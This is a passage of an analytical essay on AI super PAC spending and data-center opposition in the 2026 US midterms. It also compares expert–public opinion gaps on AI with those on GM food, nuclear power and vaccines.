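Most of the networks' early advertisements did not mention AI. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements supported Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer in Texas. Gold reports that it called him a "Trump conservative" and referred only to "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that many candidates with AI super PAC support endorsed the technology on their websites, but most of the advertisements did not mention it. The newspaper linked this to polls showing that voters were sceptical of AI.

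Unpopularity can't be the whole explanation. Political Bytes (2026) reports that the competing super PACs focused on subjects such as immigration and health care. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, so Public First could have campaigned on regulation without offending them. It evidently thought other subjects would win more votes because voters cared more about them. Groups with a single cause often campaign this way.

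An advertisement about immigration can help elect a sympathetic legislator or warn other legislators, but it doesn't persuade anyone that AI is good or bad. These campaigns were therefore aimed at Congress as much as at voters, and they don't show how much either story about AI appeals to the public.

Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York, for wanting to regulate AI at the state level. By autumn, candidates were also raising the subject. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a Washington Post analysis which found that candidates' online posts about data centers went from mostly positive in 2024 to clearly negative in 2026. Republicans' posts were more negative than Democrats'.

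Criticising data centers may not have helped Democrats much. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who featured data centers in advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. The magazine suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates who were already behind may also have been more willing to try a new message. Both explanations are compatible with the advertisements having cost no one votes.

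Counting all the messages in the advertisements would be difficult. The Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026), a library compiled by industry critics, covers ten groups but can't include every digital advertisement.

### The Bores primary

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first AI safety laws to pass a state legislature. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. Leading the Future made him its first target. According to totals based on federal filings, it spent about $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him. Press reports put Public First's spending at about $15 million.

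Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23. HR NEWS reports that with 85% of the votes counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, had 39.1%. Jack Schlossberg was third with 11%.

Public First spent more for Bores than the industry's Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher also had help from a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, which spent $10 million, and Nadler, Bloomberg and the governor endorsed him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in all, which made the race the most expensive House primary of the year. Bores lost by four points, and in such a crowded race his defeat could have had several causes.

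Lasher, who beat Bores, also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Some observers thought the attacks had even helped Bores by letting him run against the AI industry. Bores said that the spending had raised the issue's profile, which is plausible, though as the losing candidate he had reason to want to believe it.

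The campaign caused trouble for its sponsors. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

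Both networks then spent little on the general election, though Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash in late October. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and quoted observers who thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was. But Public First, whose position was popular, cut its spending even more sharply. Leading the Future says primaries are a better place to make candidates known and influence their approach to AI. Primary electorates are also smaller, so the same money reaches a larger share of voters.

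### What the win rates hide

Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's in November. NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed (85%) and 10 of the 17 Public First backed (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including the Mississippi Senate race, so its final total could reach 43.

Most of that difference could arise without either network influencing any voters. Suppose favourites in safe seats win 95% of the time and candidates in close races win half the time. A network that backs 40 favourites in safe seats and eight candidates in close races should expect 42 of its 48 candidates to win, or 88%. One that backs five favourites in safe seats and 12 candidates in close races should expect about 11 of 17 to win, or 63%. These splits are invented, but Leading the Future spent mostly on safe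 seats in the general election.

In *Election results*, Molly White, who runs the tracker, therefore reports money in competitive races separately from money that backed likely winners. The table shows five close races from Sataua, with vote shares as of the morning after the election.

| Race | Candidate | Backed by | Approximate support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and a linked super PAC | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
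| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | More than $500,000 | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
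| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Party explains these results better than AI money does. Democrats won all four races in which they ran, whichever network opposed them. Graham's defeat doesn't show that the money hurt her, because much of it arrived in the final weeks, when her seat was already in danger.

November results also leave out the primaries, where money was most likely to matter and which usually decide who represents a safe district. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, narrowly won her primary after a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million on the race. Leading the Future's win rate counts only the candidates it supported, so it excludes the group's campaign against Bores.

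Winning candidates may not vote as their backers hope. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries in Congress, wants federal guardrails. Public First can be more confident of some of its winners, including Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law, and Wiener, who wrote the California AI bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

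### A major factor for many, the main issue for few

In the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin also report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 76% would oppose a new one in their community. Two-thirds of voters in the same poll said AI would harm society more than help it.

Some reports describe the 56% who gave the first two answers as voters moved by "AI and data centers". The question seems to have been specifically about AI data centers, so it can't show how many people were thinking about job losses or loss of control. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. This may not be independent confirmation, because in 2025 the research company SSRS ran one exit-poll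 operation for six news organisations, including CBS News and NBC.

Few voters ranked AI as their top issue. In NBC's October poll, 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last on its list of what had driven people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The economy, high fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher in the exit polls.

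These findings are compatible, because voters in an exit poll can call several issues major. A voter angry about petrol prices, corruption and a data center near her home can say that all of them mattered a lot, but if a pollster makes her choose one, she may well choose prices. Respondents also give up nothing by rating a single issue highly, which tends to push the numbers up. Some people may have decided how to vote for other reasons and only later agreed that data centers were a factor.

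AI has nevertheless become a higher priority for voters. Reason points out that almost nobody would have named data centers as the top issue in 2024. Blue Rose Research's issue ranking showed a similar rise. Cygnal's respondents also listed AI companies, data centers, health insurers and drug companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

### Data centers and the Democratic swing

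Mills reports that voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Republican and Democratic areas voted similarly.

A voter can oppose a data center on a ballot measure without giving up anything else she wants from a candidate, so opponents could win 40 of 41 local contests while the issue still decides few votes for Congress. The 41 places were not typical of the country, because such measures usually appear where a company wants to build and local people have already organised, or where officials expect a fight.

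It is much harder to say how far the issue helped Democrats win Congress. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that three of the Democrats who won governorships long held by Republicans, in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, had taken hard lines on data centers. Many data centers are being built in all three states. But Democrats did well across the country, and President Trump was unpopular for many other reasons.

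The best statistical evidence comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among people who opposed local data centers, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. That gap exaggerates the issue's effect, since 76% of Democrats opposed them, compared with 52% of Republicans. But opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The survey can't show which opinion came first. Someone who had already turned against Trump might dislike data centers because he promotes them.

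CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a local data center and voted Republican anyway. A rough calculation also suggests that the issue had a small direct effect. If 3% of voters chose on data centers alone, and split two to one for Democrats instead of evenly, the Democrats' lead would grow by only one point. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, the Democrat beat Graham by more than four points.

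The calculation could miss an indirect effect. Many voters blame data centers for higher electricity bills, so some who named the cost of living as their main concern may have had data centers in mind. This effect is hard to measure because some candidates changed position. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, once promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but later announced a halt to new data center permits. His Democratic opponent called the halt a sham, and Abbott lost. A better test would compare the swing in places where a data center was proposed to the swing in similar places where none was.

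People can also oppose a data center without accepting the risk story. In the August survey, only 13% of opponents gave distrust of AI or its industry as a reason, while 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thinks broader anxiety about AI still influences how people see the buildings. Focus groups offer some support for his view, as some participants called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance.

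### How each side explained the result

Brad Carson of Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". He also said Graham's defeat shows "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Shaunna Thomas, founder of Guardrails Alliance, attributed the result to the revolt against data centers and said Republicans suffered for siding with the technology industry.

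Both have reason to claim the result for their cause, though Carson's network lost seven of its 17 races. Thomas's group can point to the defeats of Aaron Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman, after spending more than $1 million against each. But Flint's defeat also fits the national swing. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a Hart Research exit poll, released by the environmental group Climate Power, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters. That advantage may not have gained them many votes.

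Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works on technology, told Miller and colleagues that her party's "beat China" argument did not resonate where it needed to. Because she had little to gain by saying so, her opinion is some evidence that one of the abundance story's main political arguments failed. Testing this would require exit polls that ask about China.

Leading the Future also claimed successes and plans to spend again in 2028. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, argued that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about passing it needs a broad coalition. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. That may make them reluctant to defend AI companies in public. But a bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, so the companies can still defeat or weaken it with far fewer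 allies than its supporters need.

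## Earlier gaps between experts and the public: GM foods, nuclear power and vaccines

Three earlier disputes offer limited encouragement to supporters of AI who hope that people will worry less as they learn more. American scientists have long been more favourable than the public to genetically modified (GM) food, nuclear power and compulsory childhood vaccination. Since 2014, opinion of GM food has stayed negative, support for nuclear power has recovered, and support for requiring vaccines has fallen among Republicans.

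*Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (Funk and Rainie, 2015) compared two surveys from 2014, a phone survey of 2,002 US adults and an online survey of 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS).

| View | Scientists | US adults | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM foods are generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% | 51 |
| The US should build more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% | 20 |
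| Childhood vaccines should be compulsory | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| The US should allow more offshore oil drilling | 32% | 52% | 20 (public higher) |
| The US should use more fracking for oil and gas | 31% | 39% | 8 (public higher) |

The last two rows show that scientists don't favour every technology more than the public does. AAAS members come from every branch of science, so few of them were specialists in GM crops. 53% of the engineers favoured fracking, but only 25% of the biologists and medical scientists did. The size of a gap can therefore depend on which scientists answer, as it does with AI.

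### GM foods

Americans' opinion of GM food has not improved. In October 2019, 51% thought GM foods were worse for people's health than other foods and 7% thought they were better, according to Pew figures in Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020). The International Food Information Council (IFIC, 2025) found that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of biotechnology in food production rose from 27% in 2016 to 37% in 2025, while the share who said they didn't know enough to judge fell from 25% to 15%. IFIC uses an opt-in panel, so the levels are uncertain, but the food industry helps to fund it and had little reason to want this result.

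One explanation is that many people object on moral grounds. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) found that 64% of their US sample opposed GM food, and 71% of them agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks. That is about 45% of the whole sample, and evidence of safety shouldn't change the mind of anyone who means it literally. Those who agreed were also more easily disgusted. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2020) disagreed with this interpretation, arguing that many people who choose the absolute answer are still thinking about consequences. Someone who doesn't believe the risks could ever be small may ignore that part of the question.

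Overconfidence may also keep strong opponents from changing their minds, because people who feel well informed have little reason to read more about a subject. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) asked people in the United States, France and Germany how well they understood GM food, then gave them a science quiz. People with more extreme opposition rated their understanding higher but scored lower on the quiz. The study can't show that ignorance caused the opposition, though, and the pattern didn't appear for climate change, where political loyalties matter more.

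The dispute over GM food was always about more than whether it was safe to eat. *The state of the ‘GMO’ debate* lists corporate control of seeds, pesticide use and the welfare of small farmers among the public's most common concerns. Large maize and soybean farms adopted GM crops early, while shoppers got a product that looked and tasted the same as before. *Towards social acceptability of genome-edited plants in industrialised countries?* concludes that the rapid spread of GM crops in the United States did not profoundly change public opinion.

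Europe was more hostile to GM food, partly because of timing. British ministers had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. GM soybeans reached European shops the same year. Twenty years later, more than 60% of Poles in one survey opposed the production and sale of GM food. But the gap between scientists and the public is sometimes narrower in Europe than in the United States. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* cites an Italian survey in which 81% of agricultural scientists and 54% of the public thought GM food was safe.

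Food companies long resisted compulsory labels, fearing that shoppers would read them as a warning. But when Vermont became the only US state to require labels, opposition to GM food fell by 19% there relative to the rest of the country (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018). Labels may have reassured people by giving them a choice. A national rule took full effect in 2022, but IFIC's figures suggest that it has not made Americans friendlier to GM food overall. Few people seem to use the official label. Ten percent of shoppers look for the word "bioengineered", which the rule requires, and 30% look for "non-GMO", which companies use to sell food made without GM ingredients (Phillips, 2025, *As Harvest Season Meets Holiday Tables, New IFIC Research Reveals Americans Increasingly*).

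### Nuclear power

Support for nuclear power has recovered among both Republicans and Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports that the share of Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. If scientists' views have not changed since 2014, the gap between them and the public has shrunk from 20 points to about six.

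Accidents at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) gave people vivid examples of the kind of disaster they dread, but they don't fully explain changes in public opinion. In the long-running polling reported in Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, support peaked at 62% in 2010 and still exceeded opposition in 2015, four years after Fukushima. Opponents reached a majority only in 2016, when fuel was cheap. Gallup suggests that people saw less need for nuclear power then, and that inflation since 2021 may have helped support recover.

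People's stated reasons fit this account. When Pew Research Center asked supporters of nuclear power for their main reason, 40% said it was clean or low in carbon, while only 13% said it was safe. Among opponents, 44% mentioned safety. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm that specialises in nuclear energy, also found more support among people who considered energy a serious national problem. Support therefore seems to have recovered more because people increasingly want the power reactors produce than because they worry less about accidents, although a survey of current reasons can't show what changed people's minds.

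Many Americans still oppose having a nuclear plant nearby, even though overall support for nuclear power has recovered. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 53% would oppose a plant in their own area, down from 63% in 2001, while 45% would favour one. In Pew's survey, 74% of men and 44% of women favour more plants, which is still a far wider gap than on AI.

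### Vaccines

The change on vaccines has come mostly from one party. In Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025), the share who thought schools should require the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine fell from 82% in 2019 to 69% in 2025. Republican support dropped from 79% to 52%, while Democratic support remained stable. (The 2014 question covered childhood vaccines in general and explicitly offered parental choice, so its 68% is not a fair starting point for this trend.)

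Another survey found less change in support for the requirement. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) put support at 77%, and its polling partner, de Beaumont Foundation (2026), describes that as unchanged since 2021. But the share of Americans who called childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 70% in 2022 to 57% in 2026, after rising from 54% in 2019.

Much of the disagreement over vaccines is about whether to require them. Pew Research Center found that 84% of Americans thought the MMR vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, while 69% supported the school requirement, so at least 15% of Americans, and at least 26% of Republicans, accept the medical case but don't support the rule. The de Beaumont Foundation quotes Gillian SteelFisher, who led the Harvard survey, as saying that opposition to vaccine policies is often "more about parental rights than vaccine safety". Teaching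 people more immunology would do little to win support for the requirement from those who already agree that the vaccine works.

The timing suggests that the fight over COVID-19 rules turned vaccination into a mark of party loyalty. Republican support for the MMR requirement had already fallen to 57% by 2023. Republicans have also come to distrust the researchers. In Pew's survey, 45% of Republicans said drug companies' interests influence childhood vaccine research most of the time, compared with 22% of Democrats.

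Trust can fall just as quickly among supporters of the other party when different people take charge. In January 2026 the Trump administration cut back the recommended childhood vaccine schedule. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found that the share of Democrats who trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for vaccine information fell by nine points in a few months, to 55%. Advice to "trust the experts" also became harder to follow, because the government and paediatricians disagreed. Axios (2026) reports that 35% of Americans had more confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics than in the CDC, while 8% had more confidence in the CDC.

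Small changes in behaviour can matter a lot because measles spreads easily. CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large ‘malleable middle’ on vaccine misinformation* (2026) reports MMR coverage of 92.5% among kindergarten children, below the national target of 95%. The US had 2,288 measles cases in 2025.

### Whether teaching people the facts helps

Many scientists blame such gaps on ignorance. In Funk and Rainie's survey, 84% of AAAS members called the public's limited knowledge of science a major problem. The *information-deficit model* is the stronger claim that people reject a technology because they lack the facts, and that teaching them the facts will persuade them to accept it.

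People who know more about science tend to view it more favourably, but the link is weak. Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found a correlation of about 0.08 between knowing scientific facts and having a positive attitude to science, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences in attitude between people. Education also explains only part of the gap between the public and scientists. In 2014, 49% of US college graduates thought GM foods were safe. If the whole public had answered as graduates did, the gap with scientists would have shrunk only from 51 points to 39. Education made no significant difference to views on compulsory vaccines.

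Experiments are a better test, and they sometimes find that teaching changes attitudes. Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues (2019) taught students about the science of GM food over five weeks. The students became more positive about it, more willing to eat it and less likely to think it risky. But few people will take a five-week course, and students who sign up for one may be unusually open to persuasion.

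Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2014) had much less success with vaccines. They tested four messages on 1,759 US parents, including a correction of the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and pictures of children with the diseases it prevents. None of the messages made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child. The correction reduced belief in the link with autism, but it made parents who already disliked vaccines less willing to vaccinate. Later researchers have rarely reproduced such backfires, so the safer conclusion is that correcting a false belief may not change the decision.

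Another approach is to tell people that scientists agree. In theory, people who learn this first correct their estimate of what scientists think, then bring their own beliefs closer to the scientists', and finally become more supportive of the policies that follow from those beliefs. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments, mostly on climate change and GM food. A single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but changed their own beliefs by only 0.12. If opinions followed a normal curve and half of an audience already believed GM food was safe, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 55%.

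Telling people how much experts agree can have a small but worthwhile effect that lasts. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2022) surveyed Czech doctors and found that about 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while most of the public thought only about half did. People who learned the true figure were about four percentage points more likely to be vaccinated, and the difference lasted for nine months. The message had the advantage that doctors did agree, the public had badly underestimated their agreement, and people generally trusted doctors on the subject.

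### How far AI resembles these cases

Researchers have looked to these earlier disputes for lessons about AI. In *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* (2018), the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, considered what people who communicate about AI could learn from nuclear energy and genetic modification. In *Go Mobilize?* (2023), Charlie Harrison asked what campaigners who want to pause AI could learn from Europe's protests against GM crops. Each side can find a useful precedent, which is a reason to check how closely the earlier disputes resemble the one over AI.

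The biggest difference is that AI experts are much more divided. Most scientists thought GM food was safe and vaccines should be compulsory, and a smaller majority favoured nuclear power. AI experts are hopeful on average, but one in five of those Pew surveyed thought major harm to humans was extremely or very likely. An honest message about expert consensus would have to mention that minority, which might make readers more worried if they had assumed nearly all experts were hopeful.

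Some of the starkest warnings about AI also come from the companies that build it. Anthropic told its investors that advanced AI might lead to human extinction, which a seed company would be unlikely to say about its maize. Members of the public who worry about losing control of AI are therefore siding with one group of experts against another, whereas people who think vaccines cause autism are rejecting expert opinion.

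The experts' financial interests are also harder to set aside with AI. Critics of GM food and vaccines complained about company money too, but thousands of scientists with no stake in a seed company could examine the evidence. Many of the people who know most about the newest AI models work for the companies that sell them, so the public has fewer independent experts to turn to.

AI also changes much faster. Of the 94 reactors operating in the United States in 2025, 85 started up in the 1970s or 1980s, so engineers have had decades of experience with them. AI companies replace their models within months. A year without harm from a chatbot is weak evidence that a successor able to act on its own for days will be safe, so experts' reassurances may soon be out of date.

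One difference between AI and GM food favours the abundance story. Most people who eat GM ingredients don't notice them and get no obvious benefit, but about half of US adults use chatbots and can judge for themselves whether they help. If visible benefits win people over, AI should gain public acceptance more easily than GM food did. So far, though, wider use has not made Americans as a whole less worried.

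### Mistaken fear or reasonable judgement

People who think public wariness is an error have strong evidence in these earlier disputes. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is false, and children have caught measles because their parents believed it and refused the vaccine. Fear of a technology can also lead a country to use a more harmful one. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019) estimated that Germany's decision to close nuclear plants caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution, because coal replaced much of the power. Nobody can identify the individual victims, as in Andreessen's argument about delayed cures.

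The opposing argument is that people often judge the institutions behind a technology, which can be sensible when they can't check the science. After Chernobyl, radioactive caesium fell on sheep farms in Cumbria, in northern England. Government scientists said restrictions on selling the sheep would last about three weeks. Brian Wynne (1992) explained that the scientists had relied on research into clay soils, whereas the peaty soil of the local hills kept the caesium available to the grass. Farmers who doubted the forecast knew the land better than the scientists did, and they were right to doubt it, since some restrictions lasted until 2012.

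Experts are even less able to correct the public on questions of fairness. A toxicologist can show that GM maize is safe to eat, but not whether a farmer should have to buy seed from one company every year. A computer scientist may likewise know how well an AI system writes legal contracts but not whether the savings will go to clients, law firms or the system's owner, so a junior lawyer who worries about that has not misunderstood the technology.

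I find neither case convincing as a general explanation of public wariness, because the same person can hold both a false belief and a reasonable objection.

A parent who wrongly believes that vaccines cause autism may still have a defensible view about whether the state should require them. Experts can check and correct claims that evidence could settle, such as the claim that an existing chatbot uses a bottle of water per question. But whether a 5% chance of catastrophe is worth taking for faster cures depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, and experts have no special authority over that.

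### Which lessons carry over

The best-supported lesson is that time and wider use don't reliably close the gap between experts and the public. GM crops spread across American farms while most people thought the food was unsafe, so a technology can succeed commercially without persuading the public. Whether public wariness stops a technology depends on politics and markets. Europe had similar technology but more organised opposition, and it approved no new GM crops for about five years from the late 1990s.

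The recovery in public support for nuclear power suggests that opinion can improve when people want what a technology provides, even if they still think it has dangers. If the same is true of AI, messages about specific benefits such as medical research would work better than general assurances of safety. This lesson is less certain than the first because it rests on one technology, whose dangers had been familiar for decades. A serious AI accident could also undo any improvement in opinion.

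Nuclear power also shows that people can support a technology nationally but oppose it locally, and data centers face even more local opposition. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* used parallel wording for both and found that 71% of Americans would oppose a local data center, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. Opposition to a local nuclear plant was 63% in 2001, still below the figure for data centers. Relatively few opponents of data centers object to AI itself, so better arguments about AI would probably not win them over, though lower electricity bills or a quieter building might.

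The history of vaccine opinion suggests that party loyalty could hurt both those who promote AI and those who urge caution. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about requiring the MMR vaccine in 2019, but by 2025 they were far apart, although the vaccine had not changed. Views of AI have also begun to divide by party. If that continues, people may judge a claim about AI by who makes it, and a scientist who appears with a politician could lose half the audience before presenting any evidence.

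Consensus messages transfer least well to AI as a whole, but they could still work on narrower questions where experts agree, such as whether current chatbots give people false information. Researchers would first need to find out what the public thinks AI experts believe. The Czech message worked because people were wrong about their doctors' views by some 40 points. Without a similar misunderstanding about AI experts, a consensus message would have little to correct.
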